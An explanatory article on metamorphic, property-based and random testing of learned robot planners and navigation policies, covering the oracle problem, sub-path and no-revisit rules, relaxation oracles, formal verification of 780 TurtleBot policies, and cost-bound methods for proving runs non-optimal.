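# Metamorphic, property-based and random testing of learned planners and navigation policies

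## How a learned planner is tested when the best plan is unknown

A learned planner is a neural network that carries out a whole task, such as finding an object in a house, by choosing a robot's actions one after another. Its behavior comes from training, so testers have no hand-written rules to check. Instead, they run the planner on many tasks and look for faults in what the robot does. Metamorphic, property-based and random testing are three ways to do this. Software engineers have used them for decades, but their use on neural networks that make sequences of decisions is recent. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covered work from 2018 to early 2023 and selected 18 papers, more than half of them from 2022 or later.

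Much of this work addresses the problem that a tester can usually see whether a robot has found an object but seldom knows the best way to find it.

### Policy, run and cost

A robot might search for a mug in a flat represented as a grid of squares. At each step it sees the squares in front of it and can move ahead, turn left or turn right. Its policy is the function that picks the next action from what it observes. In the setup Mazouni and colleagues describe, the policy is a network that assigns a probability to each possible action, and the robot takes the most probable one. Some networks use only the current observation, while others also keep a memory of earlier ones. Without that memory, the robot may be unable to tell an unexplored bedroom from one it left a minute ago.

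A run is one execution of the policy, from a start state (where the robot, the furniture and the mug are) to the end of the task. Its trajectory is the record of its states and actions. If nothing in the flat moves by chance, the start state determines the whole run. When chance plays a part, as with traffic on a road, the same start state can lead to different runs. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) fix the simulator's random seed to make a run repeatable.

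The cost is the number a tester uses to compare runs, usually the count of steps. If the robot reaches the mug after 30 actions, the run's cost is 30. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also allows for execution time, energy or path length. The choice of measure affects the result because a turn on the spot adds a step but no distance, so the run with the fewest steps may not have the shortest path.

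### The four parts of a test

To test the mug-finding robot, a generator first produces test cases, each with a start state and an instruction. The tester then runs the policy on each case, usually in a simulator, and an oracle checks the run for faults and returns a verdict of pass or fail. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lands a spaceship. The test case starts the craft at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks that it lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

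Most robot benchmarks use an oracle that checks only the final state. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a robot that has to put a bowl in a cabinet drawer and close the drawer. The run passes if the drawer ends up closed with the bowl inside. This check is automatic and takes little effort, but it also passes some runs that succeed by accident. In many passing runs from earlier experiments, the robot dropped the object just outside the cabinet, and closing the door happened to push it in.

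*MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of result "false positive success". In one example, a robot takes three steps where two would do. In another, a robot misjudges a 2-meter door as 1.8 meters high but still gets through because it is 1.7 meters tall. The missed problems are not always harmless. In manipulation experiments, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) found that final-state oracles often passed runs with unstable grasps, minor collisions or needlessly long paths. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behavior, notes that robots differ by degrees in progress, safety and quality of execution, which a single success-or-failure label cannot capture.

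One remedy is to check each step of a task. *MANGO* splits an instruction into steps such as opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it and closing the door, and attaches an oracle to each so that a tester can see which step went wrong. But these checks still don't show how long the steps should have taken.

### The oracle problem

The trajectory shows whether the robot drove into a table, because the robot would appear in an occupied square. But when the robot reaches the mug in 30 steps, the trajectory shows that it succeeded, not whether 20 steps would have been enough. This is a case of the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the situation where no oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct) exists, or where one exists in theory but would take too many resources to apply.

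In a small enough grid, the tester can find the best plan by searching through all the possibilities, but the number of states soon grows too large. A ten-by-ten grid gives the robot 400 combinations of square and heading. Adding five movable boxes, each on any of the 100 squares, raises the count to as many as four trillion states. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) points out that deciding whether a policy could have done better from a given state includes the problem of optimal planning, while people have most reason to learn a policy where planning is infeasible. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* also says that deciding whether a policy could have done better is as hard as optimal planning.

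A lower limit on a plan's cost cannot by itself confirm that a policy is at fault. Suppose the mug is 12 squares away, counting moves along the grid and ignoring walls. No run can take fewer than 12 steps. The robot took 30, but a wall may make 30 the minimum. Steinmetz and colleagues show that the same is true of any lower limit, however good, because confirming a fault requires an actual solution that beats the policy's. A lower limit can only clear a run, as it would if the robot had reached the mug in exactly 12 steps.

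Another option is to ask people. In *Decictor* (2024), a study of non-optimal driving decisions in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, people checked by hand that the starting scenarios showed optimal decisions. For one of the study's counts, a decision qualified as non-optimal only if all the authors agreed. Requiring unanimity excludes doubtful cases, where the car's alternative route might also look reasonable to a person, but it is slow and would be hard to apply to thousands of runs.

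### Hard failures and non-optimal decisions

A hard failure is a run in which the robot collides with something or does not complete the task. A non-optimal decision is a run that does complete the task although a cheaper successful run exists. Wu and colleagues define it formally. Let Θ(L, E) be the set of action sequences that complete instruction L in environment E, and let C(θ) be the cost of a sequence θ. Then a sequence θ in Θ(L, E) is a non-optimal decision if and only if

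there is some θ′ in Θ(L, E) with C(θ′) < C(θ).

The definition does not require the shorter sequence to be the best one, so any successful sequence of 29 steps is enough to show that the 30-step run was not optimal. Wu and colleagues show this with a planner called SPOC, which took 367 steps through several rooms to find the toilet in a simulated house. When they added an intermediate goal, which should if anything have lengthened the trip, SPOC took 113 steps. They did not have to work out the shortest route, because the second run showed that at least 254 of the original steps were avoidable.

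The definition is strict in other respects. It has no threshold, so a run that wastes one step counts as much as one that wastes 254. It also ignores what the robot could have known. If a robot sensibly looks for the mug in the kitchen first and then finds it in the bathroom, its decision counts as non-optimal, because a shorter sequence goes straight to the bathroom.

The word "decision" is slightly misleading too, since the definition applies to a whole run. Steinmetz and colleagues explain why judging actions one by one would miss some faults. For example, a robot might be in a corridor with a room at each end and a mug in each room, where it succeeds if it reaches either mug, however many moves it takes. At either end, walking to the other end is an acceptable first move, because the robot can still enter the room there. But a robot whose policy makes this move at both ends walks back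 and forth forever and never reaches a mug, even though each action is part of some successful plan.

Hard failures are simpler to detect, but they are not always the policy's fault. Eniser and colleagues give the example of traffic that makes a crash unavoidable. They therefore count a state as a bug only if the policy's probability of failing from it is higher than the lowest probability any policy could achieve. In the grid world, a robot locked in a room without the mug would fail under any policy, so that state is not a bug.

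Steinmetz and colleagues treat an avoidable failure as the extreme case of a plan that costs too much. They give a run its ordinary cost if it reaches the goal and an infinite cost if it does not, and they call a state a bug if another policy would get a lower cost from there. The lowest possible cost is usually unknown, so their oracles can confirm some bugs but not all, and a run may be poor even if no oracle reports a bug.

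### What the three families assume

The three families of tests differ in how much the tester has to assume about correct behavior.

Property-based testing relies on a property, a rule that every correct run satisfies. For the mug-finding robot, one property is that it never enters an occupied square. The approach goes back to *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property as a small function that returns true or false, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs by default. If the property fails on an input, the tool reports that input. For example, one property of a function that reverses lists is that applying it twice gives back the original list.

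Metamorphic testing relies on a rule about how the results of two or more runs must compare. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it as a way to derive new test cases from old ones that had revealed no error. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a graph. A tester can easily check that the returned path uses real connections, but in a large graph cannot easily check that it is the shortest. If every connection works in both directions, though, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program both ways without knowing the correct length, and if the two lengths differ, at least one of them is wrong.

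The original run is the source run, and the run on the changed input is the follow-up run. The tester might start with a cluttered room, where the robot reaches the mug in 20 steps, and then take away a chair. Removing the chair is a relaxation, a change that can only make the task easier. If the robot now needs 30 steps, it has made a non-optimal decision, because the 20-step route is still open. Gross and colleagues note that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a planner that takes ten unnecessary steps in both rooms satisfies the relation.

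Random testing assumes nothing about correct behavior beyond what its oracle already contains. The tester runs the policy from randomly drawn start states and uses the oracle to judge each run. Many people regarded random testing as the worst way to test a program until Duran and Ntafos published *A Report on Random Testing* (1981) and *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), which did much to establish it in software engineering. The 1984 simulations suggested that it may often be more cost-effective than partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tries at least one from each. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) returned to the "counterintuitive result" that such grouping adds little, and tried to reconcile it with the intuitive appeal of partition testing.

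These families overlap. "Random" describes how a tester generates test cases, and "metamorphic" describes how the tester judges them, so one test can be both. Eniser and colleagues use random walks through a game to produce the states to test, and a metamorphic oracle to decide which of those states are bugs. In 1998, Chen and colleagues had already proposed metamorphic testing as an addition to other ways of choosing tests, including random selection.

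Properties and metamorphic relations are not sharply separated either. Zhou and colleagues call metamorphic testing a property-based method. One of the list-reversal laws that Claessen and Hughes use says that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. Checking that law takes three runs of the function, so it is in effect a metamorphic relation. Reserving "property" for a rule about a single run is still useful, because a planner that breaks such a rule has done something wrong by that rule's standard, while comparing runs can reveal waste in a run that looked fine alone.

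The overlap matters most when someone reports that one family finds more faults than another, as in a study that compares all three on indoor navigation planners. A detection rate for random testing means little unless the reader knows which oracle was used. If the oracle detects only collisions, tests from random start states cannot reveal wasted steps, however many runs the tester makes, but a metamorphic oracle can reveal many non-optimal decisions from the same start states.

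## Property-based testing: rules that every good run must satisfy

To apply property-based testing to the mug-finding robot, the tester writes a rule, such as the one against entering occupied squares, as a function that checks the trajectory. The tester also writes a generator that produces random flats with furniture, a mug and a starting square. A testing tool then generates a flat, runs the policy in it and checks the rule, repeating until a run breaks the rule or time runs out. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) describes this loop as common to the many tools that have followed QuickCheck over the last 25 years.

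Many rules apply only under a condition. The robot should be required to reach the mug only if a route exists, and randomly scattered furniture will sometimes block every route. The tester can discard those flats or write a generator that builds only solvable ones. This choice can matter as much as the rule. Keles and colleagues compared three tools on programs with planted bugs, including one that handles red-black trees, a data structure with strict requirements on its shape. When the generator made arbitrary trees and discarded the invalid ones, all three tools failed on half of the 58 tasks. QuickCheck found every bug within a second when the generator instead built each tree by inserting entries one at a time, which always gives a valid tree.

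### Shrinking a failing case

A random failing input is usually cluttered. The flat where the robot hits a table may contain 40 other objects that have nothing to do with the collision. Shrinking removes this clutter by simplifying the input a little, running the test again and keeping the simpler version if the rule still fails. The tool repeats this until no simplification it can try preserves the failure. In an example from Keles and colleagues, a random tree with 31 nodes exposed a bug that needs only one node. The result is a local minimum, so a smaller failing input may still exist.

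There are two main ways to shrink a failing input. An external shrinker edits the input directly, for instance by deleting a chair. Because it ignores the generator's constraints, it may produce an invalid input on which the rule fails for the wrong reason. An integrated shrinker simplifies the random choices fed to the generator and reruns it, which keeps the input valid. But simpler choices don't always produce a smaller input. In one experiment in *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026), the integrated shrinker reduced the input in only 20% of trials.

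*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies the same idea to the Leo Rover, a mobile robot that a neural network steers around a marked circuit using camera images. The rule is that the rover must stay inside the lines. To shrink a failing run, the method moves the starting point closer to the failure. In the paper's worked example, the rover leaves the circuit at the 17th recorded position. It still leaves when it starts from the 9th position, and then from the 13th. It stays on the track when it starts from the 15th, so the algorithm goes back and selects the 14th.

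Their simulator complicates this because small differences in timing can make the same start fail once and succeed the next time. Their basic algorithm therefore runs each candidate 30 times and tests statistically whether the original failure is still there. The shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the full-length ones. With a faster version of the algorithm, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the three circuits and above 80% on the third. They suggest that shorter tests probably reproduce the failure more often because random variation has less time to build up.

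### Safety, progress and waste

The properties that testers write for planners fall into three rough groups. Safety rules require that something bad never happens, and a single step can break them. They are easy to check but also easy to satisfy, since a robot that stays still won't hit anything.

Progress rules require the robot to eventually reach a goal, such as a mug. These rules are hard to test because a robot that has wandered for 1,000 steps might still arrive on the next one. Testers can set a step limit or look for evidence that the robot is stuck. If the policy has no memory and nothing happens by chance, a robot that returns to an earlier state, with the same square, heading and surroundings, will choose the same actions again and repeat the loop forever. A policy with memory might choose differently the second time, so a repeated state shows only that the robot wasted steps.

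Optimality rules concern such waste. The tester doesn't know the optimal run, so the rule must hold for any optimal run. Wu and colleagues used two such rules as baselines in their study of household navigation planners. The no-revisit rule had an average detection rate of 5.1%, and the sub-path rule had one of 12.2%.

### The no-revisit rule

On a known map, a shortest path never returns to a square it has left. Suppose the robot leaves a square and later comes back. If we delete the moves it made in between and keep only the turns, the robot ends up in the same square, facing the same way, at least two steps sooner. It can then carry on as before, so the original path was not the shortest.

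This argument holds only if the trip changed nothing else. If the robot has to fetch a key from a side room before it can open a door, the shortest run may go through the same hallway twice.

A very wasteful path can still satisfy the rule. In an empty ten-by-ten room with the robot in one bottom corner and the mug in the other, the direct route takes nine moves. A robot that goes up the first column, down the second and so on passes through all 100 squares without revisiting any, and reaches the mug after 99 moves, 90 more than necessary.

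A sensible search can also break the rule. A robot without a map might look for the mug in a dead-end corridor, find nothing and come back out over the same cells. Wu and colleagues used a more lenient version, in which an optimal planner should not revisit a grid cell "more than twice". This allows one trip into a dead end, but it also allows one pointless detour.

The size of the cells also matters, because a simulated house has no natural grid. If a thin wall runs through a large cell, even the shortest route may enter that cell twice, once on each side of the wall.

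Properties can be wrong for ordinary software as well. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes Agentic-PBT, a prompt that directs a language model to write properties for Python code, test them and report bugs. In a review of 50 of Agentic-PBT's higher-ranked reports, 28 were judged to be real bugs. A failed property is therefore a reason to examine both the system and the property.

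### The sub-path rule

To check the sub-path rule, the tester restarts the robot partway along its own path. Suppose the robot took 30 steps to reach the mug. The tester recreates the exact state after step 10, including the robot's heading and the position of the furniture, and runs the policy from there. If the restarted run reaches the mug in 14 steps instead of the original 20, the original run was not optimal, because its first 10 steps followed by the new 14 make a successful run of 24.

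In general, let C be the cost of the original run, k the cost up to the restart point and R the cost of the restarted run. If

R < C − k, then k + R < C,

so a cheaper successful run exists. This is an application of Bellman's principle of optimality, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the rest of an optimal plan, from any point along it, is itself optimal from that point. The principle requires that costs add up along the run, and that what the robot can do from a state does not depend on how it got there.

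Wu and colleagues reverse the rule, so that the restarted path should be no longer than the corresponding part of the original. A longer path shows that the restarted run was wasteful. If the robot needs 26 steps after the restart, for example, it has missed a 20-step route that the original run had already found. A shorter path shows that the original run was wasteful, so for an optimal planner R must equal C − k exactly.

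However, the rule can never reveal anything about a policy that has no memory if nothing happens by chance, because the restarted robot will do what it did before and the two lengths will always match. The robot that covers all 100 squares would pass at every restart point. The planners that Wu and colleagues tested choose each action based partly on earlier ones, so restarting them can change their route.

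The choice of restart point also matters, because a shorter restarted run can reveal only waste that came after that point. If the robot circles a sofa in its first ten steps and then goes straight to the mug, restarting at step 15 will not reveal the detour. Trying every intermediate point of a 30-step run would take 29 extra runs.

Because it compares two runs, the sub-path rule also counts as a metamorphic relation. Gross and colleagues define such a relation for a program P and inputs x and y as

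r_i(x, y) ⟹ r_o(P(x), P(y)),

which means that if the inputs are related in one way, the results must be related in another. Here x is the original start state and y is a state that the run from x reaches at cost k. The results must then satisfy R = C − k. Wu and colleagues list the rule under property-based testing, but its detection rate could equally count as a result for metamorphic testing. The no-revisit rule needs only one run, so it has no such ambiguity.

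### Verifying 780 navigation policies

Formal verification can check safety and progress rules for all inputs in a given range by using mathematical reasoning. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied it to the TurtleBot3, a small research robot that had to reach a target without a map. Its network received seven distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, along with the direction and distance of the target. At each step the robot could move forward 5 cm or turn 30 degrees left or right.

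Amir and colleagues trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% during training, which gave little reason to prefer one over another. They then checked each policy against six properties. Under three of them, the robot must not move forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, while other directions are clear. The other three rule out endless turning on the spot: alternating between right and left, or making a full circle of 12 turns in either direction. They also wanted to check that the robot always makes progress toward the target, but could not easily express that without a map.

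For each policy and property, a program called Marabou searched for an input that would violate the property. It can return such an input or prove that none exists in the range. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so Marabou can split the problem into cases and solve linear equations and inequalities in each.

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one property and 752 violated at least one collision rule. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

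| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The choice of property can change which algorithm looks best. PPO produced the fewest policies with collision violations, but Reinforce did better on alternating turns. Checking only left-hand circles would have revealed faults in five Reinforce policies, while checking right-hand circles would have revealed them in 120.

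These results are compatible with a 96% success rate because that rate measures how often the robot reached its target, while verification checks whether any input in the range breaks the rule. The collision checks also don't account for how the robot came to receive those sensor readings, so some of the violations may occur in situations it would rarely or never meet. Reinforce and PPO normally choose actions with some randomness, but Amir and colleagues treated them as deterministic for these checks. They note that the results show only that a violation is possible, not how likely it is. However, they did not count near-ties between actions as violations, and they confirmed collisions and loops on a physical robot.

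Tests on sampled runs have the opposite strengths. If a sampled run breaks a rule, the robot actually reached that situation in the simulator, but a set of runs with no violations may have missed a rare fault. For example, 100 random runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing a fault that appears in one run in 1,000. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also notes that trying a policy out cannot by itself rule out such failures.

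Even a directed search can miss many violations. Amir and colleagues tried a gradient attack, which repeatedly adjusts the sensor readings in the direction that most favors the forbidden action. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found in the same networks, and only 405 of 765 for DDQN policies. A count of violations therefore depends on how thoroughly the tester searched, even for the same property and policies.

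Thorough checking is slow, though. Collision checks usually took seconds, but checks for full circles often took hours, and about 450 of the 1,560 did not finish within the 12-hour limit. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each, a size Amir and colleagues chose partly to speed up verification. Household planners that process camera images are far larger, so for now sampled runs are the practical way to test them.

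A proof also covers only the rules that someone wrote down. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) could not guarantee absolute safety for a robot navigating without a map, so it instead guaranteed a list of constraints on collisions in particular directions. In the study by Amir and colleagues, the two policies that passed all six checks still behaved differently. One would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 meters ahead, while the other would do so only if the obstacle was at least 0.88 meters away. Keeping the larger distance can lengthen routes or prevent the robot from reaching a target near an obstacle.

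### Property tests on robots and AI agents

Property-based tests of robots have mostly checked safety and task completion. In *Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation*, Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues (2021) tested a Toyota service robot with randomly placed objects. They wrote five properties for picking up an object, including that the object ends up in the gripper and that other objects stay where they are. Checking several properties helps locate a fault. For example, if the object has moved but isn't in the gripper, the robot may have knocked it over.

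In 15 runs of a pick-and-place task, the robot satisfied an average of 37% of the properties, and in six runs it satisfied none. Most failures came from lost messages between software components, so the score is a poor measure of the robot's skill. Sohail and colleagues attribute the lost messages to running the simulation on an underpowered laptop. They left tests of learned policies to future work.

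*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes a study that tested farm robots for navigation failures by generating random virtual crop fields and checking rules that must always hold.

More recent work checks learned policies against rules about time and order, such as keeping away from one area until the robot has visited another. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for a simulated quadcopter that receives such rules along with its instructions. Across randomized environments, this policy satisfied the rules 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than one that did not receive them, and its task success rate was at most 1.8 points lower. The policy without the rules must therefore have broken them in at least about a quarter of cases, which its success rate alone would not have shown.

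AI agents that use software tools also produce trajectories, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that developers rarely turn their checks of these trajectories into reusable automated tests. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, do this by recording an agent's steps and adding automatic checks. They make the tests repeatable by replacing the language model's behavior with controlled responses, so the tests are useful for checking the software around the model but can't show whether the model would choose good actions.

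## Metamorphic relations that prove a planner could have done better

Few rules hold for every optimal run, so checking runs one at a time reveals only some kinds of waste. A metamorphic relation instead takes its standard from the planner's own result on a related task. Xu, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *MR-Scout*, give a more general form of the definition used for the sub-path rule, which allows more than two inputs:

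R_i(inputs, source outputs) ⟹ R_o(inputs, outputs).

Because the input relation R_i can include the source outputs, the tester can look at the first result before choosing the next input.

For a learned planner, each input is a start state and a task, and each output is a run with its cost. Many relations show only that at least one of the runs is wrong, but some prove that a particular run was worse than it had to be.

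### Shortest paths and the triangle inequality

When a program returns a path from x to y that passes through v, Chen and colleagues proposed running it again from x to v and from v to y, and checking that the two lengths add up to the length of the original path. They tried this on a program that overwrote its recorded distance to a point whenever it found a new route there, even a longer one. The program gave a distance of 34 from c to a, by way of d and b. Separate runs from c to b and from b to a exposed the error.

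The intermediate point does not have to be on the original path. By the triangle inequality, the shortest distance from x to y is never more than the shortest distance from x to z plus the shortest distance from z to y. If a robot takes 30 steps from the door to the mug, but its trips from the door to the sofa and from the sofa to the mug take 24 steps in total, the 30-step route was not the shortest. The SPOC planner violated this relation on its trip to the toilet, which took 367 steps without an intermediate goal and 113 with one.

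If the two legs add up to more than 30 steps and the original route passed the sofa, at least one leg was wasteful, because the robot could have reused the matching part of that route. If the sofa was off the original route, the detour may well take longer, so the extra steps don't show that either leg was wasteful. In either case, the second leg must start in the exact state where the first ended, including the robot's heading and anything it has moved.

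Testers have mostly applied such relations to programs that search a map for a path. In *Testing graph searching based path planning algorithms by metamorphic testing*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) designed six categories of relations and found dormant faults in 21 implementations of three path-planning algorithms from a commercial software project. In *Application of metamorphic testing on UAV path planning software*, Wu, Xi and colleagues proposed and proved three relations for drone path planners that search a grid. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding Algorithms* (2026) extends the approach to planners that route several agents at once. These planners may return a poor plan or miss one that exists.

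*Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) tests general AI planners, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its tool, MorphinPlan, explores some of the states reachable from the start and makes new planning tasks out of them. It then compares the planner's solutions to these tasks with the original plan, which should cost no more than going through any of those states.

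MorphinPlan chooses which states to use in its tests with the help of mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of a planner. States chosen this way exposed more mutants than three alternatives, including random states and random walks. MorphinPlan also detected non-optimal behavior in off-the-shelf planners.

### Relaxation oracles

Many tasks for learned policies lack exact laws like those that distances satisfy. Earlier tests of driving networks used rules of thumb, such as slowing down by 25% in rain, so the tester had to know how the correct action should change. The method of Eniser and colleagues requires the tester to know only which of two states is easier.

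They say that a state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy from s, there is a policy from t that succeeds whenever the first one does, however chance events turn out. In their highway game, a car must reach the end of a two-lane road without a collision. If s is a scene with three other cars and t is the same scene with one of them removed, then t relaxes s, because the remaining cars behave as before and any driving decisions that avoid a crash in s also avoid one in t.

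Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there. If π fails more often in the easier state, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t).

The first inequality is what the tester observed. The second holds because no policy can have a failure probability below the minimum. The last follows from the relaxation, which guarantees that some policy for t succeeds at least as often as the best policy for s. Together they give P(π, t) > P\*(t), so π fails from t more often than it has to, and t is a bug.

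The same inequalities put a lower bound on the avoidable failure rate. If the policy crashes in 4% of runs with three other cars and in 7% with two, some policy could keep the crash rate in the emptier scene to 4% or less, so at least three of the seven percentage points are avoidable. The tester doesn't need to know the best policy or its crash rate. The argument also applies to step counts, as with the robot that takes 20 steps to reach a mug in a cluttered room and 30 after someone removes a chair.

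Eniser and colleagues made one small change at a time. Removing every car would reveal little, because a policy that can handle heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road.

### Fixed random seeds

Estimating a failure probability takes many runs, and Eniser and colleagues used 50 for each state. A faster method is to fix the simulator's random seed, the number that determines how its chance events turn out, and run the policy once from each state. If the policy succeeds from s and fails from t with the same seed, some policy would have succeeded from t with that seed. Eniser and colleagues call the failed run a seed-bug.

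A seed-bug is not always a true bug, because the policy has to act before the outcome is known. Suppose on a clear road the left lane leads to a crash in 1% of cases and the right lane in 10%, and a good policy chooses the left. In the harder scene, a car blocks the left lane, so the policy moves right. With one seed, the right lane stays safe while another car suddenly enters the left lane further on. The policy gets through the harder scene and crashes in the easier one. This is a seed-bug, because moving right would have avoided the crash. But choosing the left lane was still correct given the information available at the time, and a policy "repaired" to go right would crash ten times as often.

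If nothing happens by chance, every seed-bug is a bug. The definition of a relaxation also becomes very broad, since any state that some policy can solve relaxes every other state. Success from s matters only because, together with the relaxation, it shows that t is solvable.

### Results on three games

In 2022, Eniser and colleagues published experiments on policies that already played three small games well. The games were the highway game, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft on its legs) and BipedalWalker (walking a two-legged robot across rough ground). They generated test states with random walks and usually kept a state only if it differed enough from those already collected. For each state where the policy failed, the oracle tried up to 500 harder versions of it to find one where the policy succeeded.

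The table gives the average number of seed-bugs over eight runs of up to 24 hours each, with and without the requirement that test states differ.

| Game | How a state becomes easier | Varied states only | All states |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | 71.2 | 96.2 |
| LunarLander | Lower the ground | 59.1 | 336.2 |
| BipedalWalker | Smooth the ground | 13.3 | 12.8 |

The LunarLander count changes more than fivefold with the same policy and oracle, so the raw bug count depends heavily on how the tester collects states.

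The highway game was simple enough to work out which failures were avoidable. On average, the metamorphic oracle found 71.2 of the 79.8 seed-bugs among the test states. The slower oracle based on failure probabilities found 553.2 of 588.7 bugs. A simpler rule, which requires the policy to take the same action in the easier state as in the harder one where it succeeded, found only 40.3 seed-bugs.

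Counting every crash would have exaggerated the policies' faults. In LunarLander, a search showed that at least half of the failures among the test states were unavoidable. Seed-bugs were a much better guide there. When Eniser and colleagues compared failure probabilities, 98% of the seed-bugs reported by the oracle also qualified as bugs.

However, those probabilities were estimates. A policy that fails 10% of the time from each of two states might easily fail five times in 50 runs from one and twice from the other. With up to 500 comparisons for each test state, some such differences will arise by chance. Eniser and colleagues left statistical confidence bounds to future work.

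Some relaxations are also more clearly valid than others. Removing a car clearly fits the definition, because the driver can repeat the same actions. Lowering the ground in LunarLander gives the craft more time, but the same engine firings would no longer land it, so the tester has to assume that some other policy would do as well. Gross and colleagues used the same method on Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and found over 100 bugs by making the pole's starting angle closer to vertical. But a smaller angle is not always easier, since a pole that leans left but is swinging back may be easier to balance than an upright one swinging to the right at the same speed. Because Cart Pole's motion is deterministic, these failures are still bugs if some policy could balance the pole from the new position.

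### Confirming bugs with cost bounds

Every proof that a run was wasteful needs an upper bound on the lowest possible cost. Any working solution provides such a bound, and relaxation is one way to obtain one. Steinmetz and colleagues showed that a lower bound cannot be used instead.

They also proved that whenever upper and lower bounds for two states together confirm that one of them is a bug, that state's own upper bound is enough to confirm it. The relaxation oracle can still find bugs by comparing two states, because a relaxation adds a fact that separate bounds don't contain, namely that t is no harder than s. The policy's own successful run from s then provides an upper bound for t.

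Steinmetz and colleagues tested upper bounds on ASNets, neural networks that learn one policy for a family of planning problems, such as stacking blocks from any starting arrangement. One oracle passed the policy's plan to Aras, a program that tries to shorten plans. Another tried every sequence of up to two actions and let the policy continue from there. If any of these runs was better than the policy's original run, the original was not optimal.

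Neither oracle was consistently stronger. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, Aras confirmed bugs in 90.1% of the test states that the policy solved, and the lookahead oracle in only 15.2%. In Satellite, which involves scheduling observations, the figures were 37.4% and 70.5%. A third method, which went back to an earlier state and used the policy's plan from there, never confirmed bugs in more than 5% of solved states in any family of problems. These percentages are minimums, since an unconfirmed state may still be a bug.

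A different policy can also supply the upper bound. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's behavior during safety tests and trains a "challenger" policy on the recordings. The method runs both from the same start states and reports an issue whenever the challenger earns more total reward. With the best training method, it found an average of 2,518 issues per task across five simulated control tasks, including Cart Pole. It assumes that the agent and its environment are deterministic, because otherwise the challenger might win by luck.

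A challenger's failure to outperform the agent does not confirm that the agent is near-optimal, although He and colleagues argue that it does. A 40-step run by the challenger does not show whether the agent's 30-step run could have been shorter, and a badly trained challenger could lose even to a badly trained agent.

### Passing bounds from one state to another

Eniser and colleagues had to design their relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) derives them from a formal description of the planning problem, starting with a simulation relation. A state t simulates a state s if every action possible in s is also possible in t, and leads from t to a state that simulates the one it leads to from s. Any plan that works from s therefore also works from t.

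The method uses a more flexible version that also measures how much easier one state is. Let c\*(s) be the lowest possible cost from s. A dominance function D gives a number for each pair of states such that

D(s, t) ≤ c\*(s) − c\*(t).

If D(s, t) is 2, then t is easier than s by at least 2. If it is −2, t may be harder than s, but by no more than 2. A program calculates D by dividing the problem into small parts, comparing the two states in each part and adding the results.

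Let c(s) and c(t) be the costs of the policy's own runs. If c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t), then

c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t) ≥ c\*(s) − D(s, t) ≥ c\*(t),

so the policy's run from t was not optimal. Suppose it reaches the goal from s at cost 5, and t is easier by 2. The goal must be reachable from t at a cost of 3 or less, so a run that costs 4 is wasteful even though it is cheaper than the run from s. An ordinary relaxation oracle would miss this. The comparison can even use an easier state. If t is harder than s by at most 2, and the policy's runs cost 10 from s and 15 from t, the run from t wasted at least 3.

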